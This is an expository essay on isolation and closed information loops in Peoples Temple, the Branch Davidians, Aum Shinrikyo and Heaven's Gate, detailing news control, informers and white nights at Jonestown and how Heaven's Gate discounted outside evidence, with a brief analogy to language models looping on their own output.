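# Isolation and closed information loops in cults and sects

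## The four groups and the idea of a closed information loop

Between 1978 and 1997, four religious groups ended in the deaths of their own members, outsiders, or both: Peoples Temple at Jonestown in Guyana, the Branch Davidians near Waco in Texas, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and Heaven's Gate in California. All four kept some distance from the society around them, and a familiar explanation traces the deaths to that distance. In this account, when a group cuts off outside contact, its members hear little except their own doctrine and nobody with another view is there to object, so the doctrine escalates until killing or dying seems the obvious next step.

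The explanation could be wrong in two ways. Contact with the outside may not be what corrects members' beliefs, since a person can read a newspaper every morning and believe none of it. A group whose beliefs go uncorrected may also stay peaceful and keep believing what it always has, without escalating. Because the four groups were chosen for ending in disaster, they cannot show by themselves whether isolation causes violence.

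### Terms

A closed information loop is a group or system whose own earlier beliefs or outputs shape almost everything it believes or produces next. An external check is information or judgement from outside the loop that can change what happens inside it. A doctor's diagnosis, a news report or an argument with a visiting brother can be a check, but not if it has no effect on the group.

Outside weight is how much a member lets outside input count. As a crude model, suppose her estimate is a weighted average of her own view and the outside view. She puts the chance of a spaceship landing this year at 90 per cent, while everyone outside the group puts it at zero. If she gives the outside view a weight of 30 per cent, her estimate falls to 63 per cent. If she gives it no weight, her estimate stays at 90 per cent however many outsiders she talks to. So a loop closes when outside input stops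 arriving, but it also closes when input still arrives and outside weight falls to zero.

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, a study of Communist indoctrination in China, the psychiatrist Lifton (1961) used the term "milieu control" for the control of all communication within an environment, including everything a person sees, hears, reads and writes, and even the person's inner dialogue. He thought such control is never absolute because it depends on people, and outside information gets in through them. The people in charge blame these leaks on misuse of the system rather than on the doctrine. Leaders impose milieu control on members, but a group can also end up in a closed loop without a censor, because its members prefer it or because someone has surrounded their building.

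Catastrophic millennialism is the expectation that a cataclysm will soon bring collective salvation. In the draft chapter *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, the religion scholar Wessinger (1998) attributes this belief to all four groups and contrasts it with progressive millennialism, the belief that human effort will gradually perfect the world. Catastrophic millennialism divides people into good and evil, us and them, so believers have little reason to take advice from outsiders, whom they see as evil.

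An exit cost is what a member loses or risks by leaving. Wessinger (2000) writes in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* that most of those who chose to leave Jonestown were white Americans with the money and connections to start again, while many black residents had nowhere to return to. At Heaven's Gate, the leaders gave doubters money to leave. Being able to leave easily does not necessarily open the information loop, though, because the doubters take their doubts with them.

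### The word "cult"

"Cult" was once a neutral term for an organised system of worship, and Wessinger points out that in this sense the Roman Catholic Mass is a cult. Since the 1970s the word has mostly been an insult. Richardson's *Definitions of Cult* describes how negative popular usage took over a technical term in sociology, and discusses the suggestion that courts should keep the word out of legal proceedings. Most scholars of religion now write "new religious movement". Atla's *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* cites a 1999 encyclopedia of religions that already treated this as the generally accepted term.

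One complaint about the word "cult" is that it is vague. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) write in *The C Word* that scholars don't agree on what a cult is. One speaker means odd beliefs, another a domineering leader and another abuse, so it is useful to ask what each speaker means. Thomas and Graham-Hyde defend the word in one setting, where it helps survivors of abuse describe what happened to them and recover.

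Wessinger objects more harshly that the label makes members look like crazed dupes, which makes force against them easier to accept. She thinks it affected how federal agents dealt with the Branch Davidians. The label also assumes a theory of "brainwashing", which is hard to square with these movements' high turnover, since most people who join one later leave.

The word "cult" can also make the claim about isolation circular. If it already means a sealed-off group under one person's control, then "cults escalate because they are sealed off" is partly true by definition. The text below therefore uses "group" and "new religious movement", and keeps "cult" only when a source uses it or when discussing the word itself.

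### The groups and their dead

Jim Jones (1931–78), a white preacher, founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially mixed, Pentecostal-style church. It moved to California in the mid-1960s and then to Jonestown, a farming settlement in the Guyanese jungle, where almost 1,000 members moved in 1977 (Moore 2006, *Peoples Temple*). Jones preached "apostolic socialism", the sharing of all goods on the model of the first Christians, and taught that race war and nuclear destruction would come before the just society. On 18 November 1978, Temple gunmen at a nearby airstrip killed the US congressman Leo Ryan, who had come to investigate, and four people with him. At the settlement, parents gave their children cyanide, and most of the adults then died of it too. How many of the adults chose to die is disputed. Moore reports that Guyana's chief pathologist believed most of the dead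 were murdered, but a senior Guyanese police official disagreed.

In total, 918 people died. *Why are there differences in the final death toll*, on the research website Alternative Considerations of Jonestown and Peoples Temple, which Moore helps to run, breaks this down into 909 deaths in Jonestown, five at the airstrip and four in Georgetown, the capital. The figure 914 also circulates. It is both the number of bodies at Jonestown and the airstrip together and the number of Temple members among the dead. Wessinger gives 913 for Jonestown alone, which is too high. The US Army reported recovering 909 bodies there, although, according to the website, no government ever produced a full list of the dead.

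Heaven's Gate grew out of a 1972 meeting in Houston between Bonnie Lu Nettles, a nurse, and Marshall Herff Applewhite, a former music professor. They identified themselves with the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation and taught that disciplined followers would leave Earth by spacecraft for a physical "Level Above Human" before the planet was "spaded under". The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline* puts peak membership at about 200. Nettles died of cancer in 1985. In 1996 the remaining members rented a mansion in Rancho Santa Fe, near San Diego, and in late March 1997 Applewhite and 38 others killed themselves there, believing that a spacecraft was travelling behind the Hale-Bopp comet. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office's *Heaven's Gate Case* confirms the 39 deaths, spread over several days, and gives 26 March as the date deputies found the bodies. Two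 absent members killed themselves later, in 1997 and 1998, which brings the total to 41 if they are included.

Asahara Shōkō, born Matsumoto Chizuo, started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers and renamed it Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes a small, ardent and well-educated following, the most committed of whom gave up their families to live in rural communes, chiefly at Kamikuishiki in Yamanashi prefecture. Asahara mixed Buddhist and Hindu practice with the Book of Revelation. At first he taught that enough enlightened people could avert a world catastrophe, but by 1990 he taught that catastrophe was certain and only his followers would survive. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. Mass arrests followed, but the movement survived under other names.

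Aum's death toll is the hardest of the four to establish, because most of the dead were outsiders and the killings ran over six years. Court documents listed 12 deaths in the Tokyo subway attack. UPI (2010) reported that a police survey had raised the number to 13, with 6,252 injured, and ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* adds a fourteenth victim, who died in 2020 after severe after-effects. For an earlier sarin attack, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, the World Religions and Spirituality Project gives seven dead, while *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives eight. The agency's page also summarises the thirteen cases in which a court convicted Asahara, and the deaths in them add up to 29, including a lawyer who had campaigned against Aum, his wife and their child. This is a minimum, because prosecutors limited the charges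 to shorten the trial, and the thirteen cases leave out two followers who died during ascetic training, in 1988 and 1993, and whose deaths the leaders covered up.

David Koresh led the Branch Davidians, who lived together at the Mount Carmel Center outside Waco. They expected Koresh to die in Armageddon and return to set up God's kingdom, and they called the sinful world "Babylon". On 28 February 1993 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms raided the building. The FBI then besieged it for 51 days, and on 19 April, after an assault with tanks, the building burned. Wessinger counts 51 adults and 23 children dead in the fire. The children include two infants born as their mothers died; without them the total is 72. Over the whole episode, Wessinger counts 81 Davidians and four federal agents dead. These figures come from a scholar who thinks the government used excessive force,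 not from an official inquiry. The community was larger than the death toll, since other members left during the siege and survived.

### Four ways for a loop to close

Leaders can control the news that reaches members. Jonestown lay deep in the jungle, and Jones himself read out bulletins from Eastern Bloc news wires. Members in this kind of loop may be willing to learn, and a radio or a candid visitor could in principle break it.

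Outside evidence can also reach members without changing their beliefs. Heaven's Gate banned television and newspapers in the mid-1970s, but in the 1990s its members made their living from computer work for outside clients, so they still had contact with outsiders. The promised spacecraft had repeatedly failed to come. When Nettles died, Applewhite told the others that she had left her body to wait for them at the Next Level. More information does little to help here, because members no longer give weight to outside sources.

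In Aum Shinrikyo the important barrier was inside the group, between the few members who knew about its weapons and the rest. From 1990 a few members with scientific training made biological and chemical weapons in secret laboratories at Kamikuishiki. Members who did not know about the weapons could not object to them, however independent their judgement. Between 80 and 90 per cent of members left after the arrests and confessions of 1995. This is consistent with many of them not having known, but police raids and public disgrace would shrink any movement.

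Outsiders can impose the isolation. At Waco, federal agents surrounded the building, and Wessinger holds that the FBI also controlled what the public learned about the people inside. The Davidians kept talking to negotiators to the end. The besiegers were best placed to open the information loop, but their tanks and armed agents were what Koresh had foretold, so what reached the Davidians from outside tended to confirm their doctrine.

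Each group is the clearest case of one kind of closure, but the kinds overlap. Aum's communes cut members off from their families as well as from the laboratories' secrets, and the Davidians distrusted the outside world, which they called Babylon, long before federal agents surrounded them.

### Training a model and running it

A language model, an AI system trained on text to predict and produce text, can enter a loop with its own output in two ways. The first is through training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its response to any input. If developers train a model on text that it or an earlier version produced, that text changes the weights, and the change persists in every later use until someone trains the model again. The second is through the context, the text from which the model computes each new piece of output. Running a model doesn't change its weights,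 but each piece it produces is added to the context. When two models exchange messages for hours, or when an agent (a language model that acts over many steps with tools, memory or messages) works from its own earlier notes, machine-written text can come to fill almost the whole context. Clearing the context ends this loop unless the notes survive in a file or someone collects the transcript as training data, in which case its effects pass into the weights. The external checks on training are human-written text and human judgements of the model's answers, while those on a running system include user messages, search results and failed program tests.

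## Controlling what comes in: news, mail and travel at Jonestown

Of the four groups, Peoples Temple came closest to having a censor. At Jonestown, its leaders chose what news residents heard, censored their letters, held their passports, and punished people who said they wanted to go home.

Much of the evidence comes through Rebecca Moore, whose sisters Carolyn Layton and Annie Moore were among Jones's closest aides and died at Jonestown. She has their letters, and she also has reason to think well of the people inside. In *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple*, Moore (2009) finds flaws in almost every kind of source. Censorship made the letters home idyllic, defectors (in her view) exaggerated some of the problems, and the deaths shaped how survivors remember the place. She relies heavily on tapes of community meetings and on the journal of Edith Roller, a former college professor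 who recorded meals, classes and punishments in 1978, before the deaths.

### From California to the jungle

In California, Temple members were active in San Francisco politics and ran care homes, so they regularly met people who disagreed with them. That changed within months as members moved to the Guyana settlement, some 4,500 miles away. About 40 people were living there in April 1977, when almost 400 more arrived, and another 500 had followed by the end of the year. Visitors took a small plane or a riverboat and then rode for miles over a dirt road. *A Sympathetic History of Jonestown* (Moore, 1985) describes a place with no telephone, daily newspaper or television, where the post came once or twice a week.

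The move to Jonestown cut residents off from the unplanned contradictions of ordinary life, such as a neighbour's opinion or a newspaper left on a bus, but the settlement was never sealed. Roller noted guests on 30 of the 210 days her journal covers in 1978. Visitors included government ministers, dentists and American consuls. Leaders usually knew they were coming and prepared the residents.

### News and letters

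Almost every day Jones read out bulletins from Tass, the Soviet news agency, over the loudspeakers. He told residents that the United States had put African Americans in concentration camps, that it was short of food and that a fascist dictatorship was close. Residents then sat tests on current events and socialist theory. After one test in June 1978, those who failed had to attend six hours of extra classes.

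Control of news is the best documented of the controls, since tapes, quiz questions and Roller's journal all survive, but it had gaps. Martin Amos, who was nearly ten, asked about Algeria at a community meeting. His class had learned that the country had plenty of petroleum, but he had read in an encyclopedia that the revolution had left its economy weak, and he wanted to know how both could be true. So a child could still check one source against another on Algeria. Claims about the concentration camps were harder to check, because an old reference book could not cover events of the previous month.

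John and Barbara Moore, the parents of Carolyn and Annie, visited in May 1978 and noticed that the news was filtered. It was mostly about wars, disasters and political trouble, and Jones had reported a border clash between China and the Soviet Union as a major war. They also found the leaders defensive, talking only with one another and feeding their own fears because nobody with an independent view took part. Yet the community's energy and enthusiasm impressed them. By another daughter's account, the Moores had long kept their criticisms to themselves for fear of losing Carolyn and Annie, which made them a weak external check even when they were there.

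Letters from Jonestown contained no criticism of the settlement. Moore treats their censorship as established but still finds them useful for studying daily routine. In April 1978 the Concerned Relatives, an organisation of former members and families, charged that Jones was also interfering with incoming mail and making residents break off contact with any relative who criticised the Temple. This charge comes from his opponents, but the one-sidedness of the surviving letters is consistent with it.

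Controlling what residents told outsiders also weakened any information that might have come back. On one tape, Jones plays a reporter so that residents can practise answering questions. When a woman begins her list of what they eat with bread and rice, he stops her because a defector had told the press that they ate nothing but rice. A man says he works eight hours a day, from seven to six, and the crowd laughs when Jones counts eleven. Residents evidently knew they were rehearsing a performance, and some seem to have enjoyed it.

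Richard McCoy, the US consul, interviewed 75 residents on three visits between August 1977 and May 1978, out of earshot of the others. He offered to escort anyone who wanted to leave, but nobody accepted. McCoy told Moore that it was silly to call Jonestown a concentration camp. He was right that most residents were not behind wire, but his interviews could not show how many wanted to leave, since a mother who left with him might be leaving her children behind. McCoy wanted to stay for a week to investigate more deeply, but his ambassador refused.

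### The radio and the passports

Jonestown's only fast link with the outside was a shortwave radio, which reached the Temple's offices in Georgetown and San Francisco. Loudspeaker announcements also came from the radio room, so the people who received messages could decide which ones to pass on. Relatives sometimes got through. In September 1977, Steven Katsaris spoke by radio with his daughter Maria. The radio traffic is unusually well documented because the US Federal Communications Commission monitored it, logging between forty and sixty hours and later giving about 25 cassettes to a grand jury.

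After the deaths, searchers found a trunk holding the residents' passports, which confirmed part of what the Concerned Relatives had alleged, that leaders had taken the passports away. Residents did travel to Georgetown and even to Venezuela for medical treatment, but Temple policy required some of their family to stay behind. Jones also encouraged their fear of the jungle, saying that a tiger had torn up a person who tried to cross it and that Guyanese soldiers would shoot anyone who ran. Someone without papers or money could still walk out along a railway line to Matthews Ridge, a former mining settlement about thirty miles away, and eleven people did so on the last day.

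The passports mattered for information as well as for movement. A resident who could come and go would have carried news both ways.

### Informers and punishments

People who arrived from San Francisco in 1978 had seen the United States more recently than Jones had, so they had good reason to doubt his claims about concentration camps there. Saying so was dangerous, because criticism counted as treason and everyone had a duty to report it, in writing or at the weekly meeting. Deborah Layton Blakey, who had handled Temple money and fled in May 1978, described an eleven-year-old boy who reported that his father had worked out a way to escape. Leaders put the father on a punishment crew and moved the boy to better quarters.

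A few informers can silence a community. If one resident in ten would report a complaint (an invented figure), someone who confides in five people chosen at random has a 41 per cent chance of being reported by at least one of them. The risk rises quickly with each extra listener, so the safest choice is to confide in no one. *Jonestown as a Total Institution*, by Gardner, Williams and Sadri, adds from survivors' accounts that a complaint might be a test of the listener's loyalty, so she had to report it for her own safety. The title uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for places such as prisons and mental hospitals, where people live and work together under a formal regime, cut off from society.

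When Monica Bagby whispered to Vernon Gosney in the autumn of 1978 that they should get out, he first thought she was trying to trap him. He decided to trust her, and both survived. Other survivors compared notes only after the deaths, and found that they had held the same criticisms for months. Mike Touchette told them that he used to drive a bulldozer into the jungle, park it and read a book. These admissions are good evidence that informing on one another worked. It kept residents from learning what their neighbours thought, which they needed to know at least as much as the outside news they were denied.

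The penalties ran from mild to severe. Roller wrote in her journal at the time that a young woman who said she wanted to return to Texas got a week on the work crew, during which she had to speak to twenty elderly residents a day and smile. Tommy Bogue, a teenager who ran away, said afterwards that guards shackled him and made him chop wood for eighteen hours a day for three weeks. Leaders also shut people in a box six feet by four for up to a week, although survivors disagree about how often. Staff kept dissenters and mentally ill people sedated in a medical unit. Gosney named three people he had seen there, including the Temple's lawyer, Eugene Chaikin.

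The Temple denied most of this. *Refutation of Blakey affidavit*, its point-by-point reply to Blakey's public charges, claimed that Jones had always encouraged disagreement, that corporal punishment had stopped many months before and that the community was almost too much of a participatory democracy. Bogue and Jones's son Stephan, neither of whom had any reason to flatter the regime, agreed that the spanking of children had ended. The claim about democracy deserves less trust, because Jones told residents to use the phrase "participatory democracy" in the rehearsal for reporters.

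### White nights

"White night" was Jones's name for an emergency in which the whole community gathered to face an attack and, if necessary, to die. Residents and survivors used the term loosely. Moore counts only the nights when people believed they were in grave danger and declared themselves ready to die, and finds about half a dozen. She matches each with an event outside the settlement.

| White night | Event that set it off |
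|---|---|
| September 1977 | A lawyer arrives with court papers in a custody case |
| January 1978 | The boy's legal parents are in Georgetown (probable) |
| February 1978 | Guyana gives the settlement's doctor only a temporary licence |
| April 1978 | The Concerned Relatives publish their accusations |
| May 1978 | Blakey defects |
| October 1978 | Guyana's prime minister and other leaders are abroad |

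The dispute over five-year-old John Victor Stoen shows the closed information loop most clearly. His mother, Grace Stoen, had left the Temple in 1976, and Jones claimed to be his father. When her lawyer came to serve papers and obtained a warrant for Jones's arrest, the three government ministers the Temple trusted most happened to be out of the country. Carolyn Layton later wrote that a coup had seemed conceivable. Newspapers could have settled the question quickly, but Jonestown had none. Residents, including children, stood at the perimeter with farm tools for days, waiting for the army.

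Outside advice reached Jonestown during the siege. The Temple's San Francisco lawyer, Charles Garry, patched telephone calls into the radio, and the activist Angela Davis told Jones to stay calm and fight the case in the Guyanese courts. According to the editor of the *Guyana Chronicle*, there were no soldiers at or near Jonestown until the day after the deaths, fourteen months after the siege. But Jones did not treat the lack of an attack as evidence against the threat. He told a cheering crowd that the CIA had practically overthrown the country and that the siege had given the community an army. If residents credited the absence of an invasion to their defences, neither an attack nor the lack of one could have shown them that they were wrong.

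Jonestown's leaders then used fear to justify more control. Supervisors made breaks and days off unpredictable so that nobody could plan an escape or a conspiracy. Jones asked why anyone would want to go home now that, he claimed, there was proof that the CIA was after them.

On 16 February 1978 the meeting lasted from six in the morning until half past ten at night. Residents discussed moving to the Soviet Union, sending volunteers to fight in Africa and hiding in the jungle. Jones finally declared that collective death was the only option left, and people queued for it. He let those with reservations speak, on condition that they went first in the queue. Roller wrote that very few protested. She thought the trouble was too small to die for and suspected that the queue was not really dangerous, but she stayed in it. Then Jones announced that nobody was going to die. Anyone watching Roller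 would have thought she believed in the plan, and she could not tell what the people in front of her believed either.

By October, residents were standing up one after another to say that they were ready to die that night. Moore concludes that the mass deaths would have been unthinkable without the rehearsals. This is plausible because the final meeting repeated themes from the earlier ones, including that an invasion was coming, that the children needed protecting and that the community had to act. But it is still an inference, and the rehearsals may also have taught people to expect that they would survive the night.

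### How outside contact arrived

Between the summer of 1977 and November 1978, Jonestown had plenty of contact with the outside world, and most of it looked like an attack. Tim Stoen, Grace's husband and once the Temple's second most powerful figure, left in June 1977 and became the chief strategist of the Concerned Relatives, who filed lawsuits, gave interviews and lobbied officials. In November 1977, a California court awarded Grace physical custody of John Victor. Residents regarded the boy as Jones's son, and Carolyn Layton argued that if they gave him up, no other child would feel safe.

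Official agencies also put pressure on the Temple, sometimes improperly. Pension cheques were the settlement's main regular income, and the US Postal Service broke federal law by sending back cheques bound for Guyana. Customs agents searched Temple cargo for weapons and found none, but their report of defectors' allegations reached the Guyanese police through Interpol, and the police let Carolyn Layton read it. The regulators who monitored the radio discussed among themselves how to "hang" the Temple. None of these agencies meant to destroy Jonestown, and there was no single conspiracy, but that was hard to tell from inside the settlement. Much of the accurate information that reached the leaders was about people who really were investigating them.

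The Temple treated warnings about mass death the same way. On 11 April 1978 the Concerned Relatives delivered a list of accusations to its San Francisco building. They quoted a letter in which a resident had told members of Congress that the community would rather die than face constant harassment, and they demanded that Jones publicly promise never to encourage anyone's death. A white night began the next day. Harriet Tropp, one of Jones's aides, answered over the radio that residents would put their lives on the line if it came to that.

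Blakey fled a month later. In a statement she signed in Georgetown, she said she feared that Jones would force everyone to die if a Guyanese court returned John Victor to his mother, and that there were plans to kill anyone unwilling. Back in the United States, she swore in *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey* that the situation threatened American lives, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* published an interview with her on 15 June. At Jonestown she was now seen as a traitor, and leaders asked residents to write about "Dad's worst pain". One fifteen-year-old wrote that part of Jones had died the day Blakey left.

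Washington did not act on the warning either. On 6 June the US ambassador cabled to ask whether he might urge Guyana to exercise its authority over Jonestown, and on 26 June the State Department refused, citing the lack of credible evidence of unlawful conduct. Such evidence was scarce partly because residents were coached for interviews and feared informers. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Death of Representative Leo J. Ryan, People's Temple, and Jonestown* (1979) reprints both cables.

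### Jones cut off

The controls also isolated Jones from people who might contradict him. The Guyanese arrest warrant and the California custody order gave him reasons to stay in Jonestown, and his health was failing. Embassy officials who met him on 7 November 1978 noted slurred speech and confusion, and an autopsy later found toxic levels of a sedative in his body. Garry, who had called the settlement a paradise a year earlier, thought he was very sick, physically and mentally.

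In 1978 Tropp sent Jones a memo about a road. People who had lived there for years, and Guyanese advisers, had warned that repairs in the rainy season would only make it worse. The leaders went ahead because "Dad wants it done", and the road got worse. Tropp wrote that the real trouble was that Jones was sometimes wrong and nobody, including her, was willing to say so. The memo is strong evidence of this because a loyal aide wrote it privately, months before the deaths. It also shows that a leader could still criticise him on paper, at least about a road, while an ordinary resident who complained about it could expect to be sent to the punishment crew.

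Jones believed only the outsiders who agreed with him, and in September 1978 the Temple brought in two who had services to sell. Joe Mazor, a private detective and former convict, had worked for the relatives and now offered to expose them. Mark Lane was a lawyer known for his conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination. When Jones heard that Mazor had tied Tim Stoen to the CIA, he wept and told the community that they finally had proof. Lane, who was on a retainer from the Temple, announced a "massive conspiracy to destroy Peoples Temple". He later went to great lengths in his own book to discredit Mazor.

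### The Ryan visit and the last meeting

Congressman Leo Ryan wrote to Jones on 1 November 1978 to announce his visit. The Temple asked him to come without reporters and to bring some people friendly to it. Against the State Department's advice, he arrived with a television crew and residents' relatives who were suing the Temple. Jones told residents that Ryan was a fascist. The Temple's own staff had prepared a fact sheet saying that Ryan had an almost straight liberal voting record, so the correct information was inside the settlement, but Jones's version prevailed. More than 800 people signed a resolution against seeing Ryan.

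Ryan's visit went better than anyone had feared on the evening of 17 November. He told the residents that some of them clearly thought Jonestown was the best thing that had ever happened to them, and they cheered for several minutes. That night Gosney slipped a reporter a note asking for help to leave. The next day fourteen people left with Ryan, along with a loyalist posing as a defector. Eleven others had already slipped away on foot. The defectors made up under 3 per cent of the community, but Jones took their departure as a catastrophe, which is easier to understand if he believed that each departure fed the conspiracy. Temple gunmen then killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip.

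Jones called everyone together before they could hear about the shooting from anyone but him. He said that someone was going to shoot the pilot of one of the planes and that an invasion would follow. Nobody in the crowd could check either claim when he then asked whether anyone disagreed. He was right that there would be killing, but the planes did not come down.

One person on the tape, Christine Miller, argued against everyone dying. She was a sixty-year-old black woman whom others respected. By several accounts, she had once told Jones that he could shoot her but would have to respect her, and he had put the gun away. She asked whether it was too late to go to Russia, a serious question because residents had been learning Russian for months in preparation for a move. Jones answered that the Soviet Union would not take them after the killings. She said that where there was life there was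 hope, which Jones himself had said at an earlier white night. She added that too few people had left for everyone else to die over it, and that the babies deserved to live.

Miller based her argument on the community's own plans and its leader's words, so nobody could dismiss her as speaking for the enemy. Jim McElvane, who had come from California two days before, told her to "hold on" and called it a beautiful day, and the crowd applauded him. She kept arguing until the others shouted her down.

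We cannot know from the tape how many of those who stayed silent agreed with her. Residents had been reporting one another's doubts for more than a year, and armed guards stood around the pavilion, so silence reveals little about what people thought. One survivor, Odell Rhodes, said that people died more or less willingly, but another, Stanley Clayton, described confusion, resistance and force. Gardner and colleagues suggest that somebody edited the tape to remove other objections. They base this partly on a second tape, of news broadcasts from the following day, which shows at most that someone was still recording. Clement Zablocki, who chaired the inquiry in Congress, called the deaths "mass suicide/murder" in his preface to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (1979).

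### What the controls leave unexplained

The sociologist John Hall gives the Temple's opponents a much larger role than the usual account does. According to Moore, he argues that relatives, journalists and government agencies together shaped what happened at Jonestown, and that the Concerned Relatives came to want the community itself to end. Moore largely agrees, without excusing the beatings and the sedation. She also uses Wessinger's idea of a "fragile" group, one that turns violent when it feels both persecuted and close to failure. The table gives this reading considerable support, since almost all the white nights in it follow something that outsiders did. The reading explains less well why a temporary medical licence was enough to set one off.

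The settlement's early history is also evidence against blaming distance alone. Between 1974 and 1976 a few dozen pioneers lived in the same jungle with fewer visitors and worse roads. A US ambassador found them relaxed and highly motivated, and one of them remembered it as almost a paradise. Talk of dying together began in California. Jones proposed it for the leadership as early as 1973, according to a defector, and he staged a test of his inner circle in San Francisco, probably in 1976. Isolation did not create the idea, but it may have cut members off from people who would have ridiculed it.

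Censorship is a weaker explanation for the aides' behavior. Carolyn Layton used the radio, visited the US embassy and read the Customs report. She also wrote Jones a memo on how a "final stand" might work, including whether and how to persuade his son Stephan. Annie Moore wrote that the main reason for dying was to keep the children safe. These women had more outside information than almost anyone at Jonestown, but they interpreted it according to their own commitments. Blakey had similar access and left. McElvane had spent only two days hearing Jones's loudspeakers when he answered Miller.

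Many ordinary residents valued the community. It offered elderly black Americans from poor city districts a clinic, company and a place without racism, and McCoy thought it was better than what they had left. Their attachment was real evidence of what Jonestown was like, even though leaders had coached them on how to express it.

Temple members who were elsewhere on 18 November offer the nearest thing to a comparison. Jones's order to die also went out by coded radio message to Georgetown and San Francisco. In Georgetown one leader, Sharon Amos, obeyed, and she and her three children died. Several dozen other members in the city survived, including the basketball team, whose players had already refused an order to return to Jonestown because they wanted to play their match. Stephan Jones, a player on the team, repeatedly radioed San Francisco to urge members not to obey, and nobody there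 died. The survivors in both cities shared the doctrine and had heard much of the same talk, but they had no guards around them and no crowd shouting, so we cannot use their survival to separate the effect of information from the effect of force.

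## Contact without correction: how Heaven's Gate discounted outside evidence

Jonestown's leaders chose what news residents heard. Heaven's Gate did not need such control in the 1990s for its members to go on expecting a spacecraft. They designed websites for paying customers, advertised in a national newspaper, held public meetings and lived in a rented mansion near San Diego, where they could have bought any newspaper. This contact with outsiders was not enough to correct their belief.

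### How much contact members had

Nettles and Applewhite at first sought large audiences, organising 130 public meetings in the United States and Canada in 1975. About 200 people came to one at Waldport, Oregon, and 33 of them joined, leaving home to follow the pair on the road. The sociologist Robert Balch came across another of these meetings in Prescott, Arizona. According to Times Higher Education, he considered asking to come along as a researcher, then decided to pose as a recruit. He and a student, David Taylor, stayed with the group for two months. They kept writing about it for decades, including in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* (2009), and other scholars rely heavily on their work for the group's early years. For the later years, researchers depend more on former members and on what the group published about itself.

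Late in 1975 the leaders split their followers into small cells around the country, told them to cut ties with the outside world, and banned television, newspapers and friendships. About half the members left. On 21 April 1976 the leaders announced that the "harvest" was closed, so nobody new could join, and that summer they gathered the remaining followers at a remote camp near Laramie, Wyoming. Even in this period members probably dealt with outsiders to earn money, repairing cars and doing technical writing and computer work.

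Contact with outsiders grew again in the 1990s. The group made a series of videotapes in 1991 and 1992, paid for an advertisement in *USA Today* on 27 May 1993, and returned to public meetings in 1994. It then put its teachings on a website and sold web design under the name Higher Source. Members wore patches reading "Away Team", a phrase from *Star Trek*, so they had evidently seen some television despite the old ban. Wessinger, citing Balch, notes that members always carried a five-dollar bill and a few quarters when they went out, in case they needed a taxi or a telephone. One member, Rio DiAngelo, moved out in the final week, saying he had work to do elsewhere for the Next Level, and kept in touch by e-mail.

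### Doubt as an offence

By then some members had spent twenty years learning to distrust their own opinions. Joining had meant giving up family and former friends and taking a new name ending in "-ody". Applewhite kept a book of procedures, which he updated every day, and Balch wrote that there was "a procedure for every conscious moment in life". Each member reported daily to a "check partner" and asked whether his or her behaviour differed from that of the "Older Members", Nettles and Applewhite. The group's written list of lesser offences included trusting one's own judgement and acting without consulting a check partner. During "tomb time", which could last for days, members did not speak to each other, and some said afterwards that they had sensed spaceships nearby.

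Heaven's Gate expected members to bring their doubts to a partner, who would help correct them, whereas a Jonestown resident could at least keep her doubts by staying quiet.

The group also explained where doubts came from. It taught that a race of fallen space beings, the Luciferians, used advanced technology to mislead humanity and had spread false versions of Christianity. It also taught that anyone who heard about the Next Level and chose "not to pursue" it became a follower of Lucifer, and that members' own doubts came from hostile spirits. At lectures, two members sat beside the leaders as "buffers" to deflect negative energy from the audience. Members therefore already had an explanation for any sceptical question from the audience, and could discount it without thinking the questioner dishonest.

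Members also could not check the central claim for themselves. Applewhite declared that he was the Next Level's only contact on Earth, and members did not go out looking for UFOs, so they had no observations of their own that could contradict him.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this brainwashing. The World Religions and Spirituality Project doubts that it was, partly because few of the people who heard the two founders speak gave up their ordinary lives to follow them. According to *Only the ways of space* (2016), a review of Benjamin Zeller's book on the group, Zeller also rejects the language of brainwashing and cults. The review says he calls the group "America's UFO religion" and traces its ideas to Theosophy (an occult movement Nettles had belonged to), New Age spiritual seeking and apocalyptic Christianity. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical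 Tool*, prefers "bounded choice", meaning that members chose freely, but only within a framework they no longer questioned.

High turnover is the usual objection to claims of brainwashing, but it is weaker evidence about the 38 people who died with Applewhite, because the rules had either worked on them or suited them from the start. Their average age was 47, most were well educated, and there is no evidence that they were mentally ill or unusually gullible.

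### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets all her news from friends with similar views is in one, but she has no particular reason to distrust outsiders, so she can still take in a good argument from them. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders. To belong, a member has to accept certain core beliefs, including reasons for distrusting everyone else.

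Exposure to outside evidence can therefore break up a bubble, but it does little to an echo chamber and may strengthen it. Nguyen invents a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that the ghosts will make outsiders call the members lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the leader's prediction comes true. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential pre-emption.

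Suppose a Heaven's Gate member thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that outsiders would laugh at the spacecraft whether or not it was real, because if it was real, the Luciferians would have deceived them. Their laughter then gives her no reason to change her mind. If Applewhite had also predicted the laughter, she may trust him a little more afterwards. The weight she gives to outsiders' views is then negative, since contact with them moves her further from what they believe.

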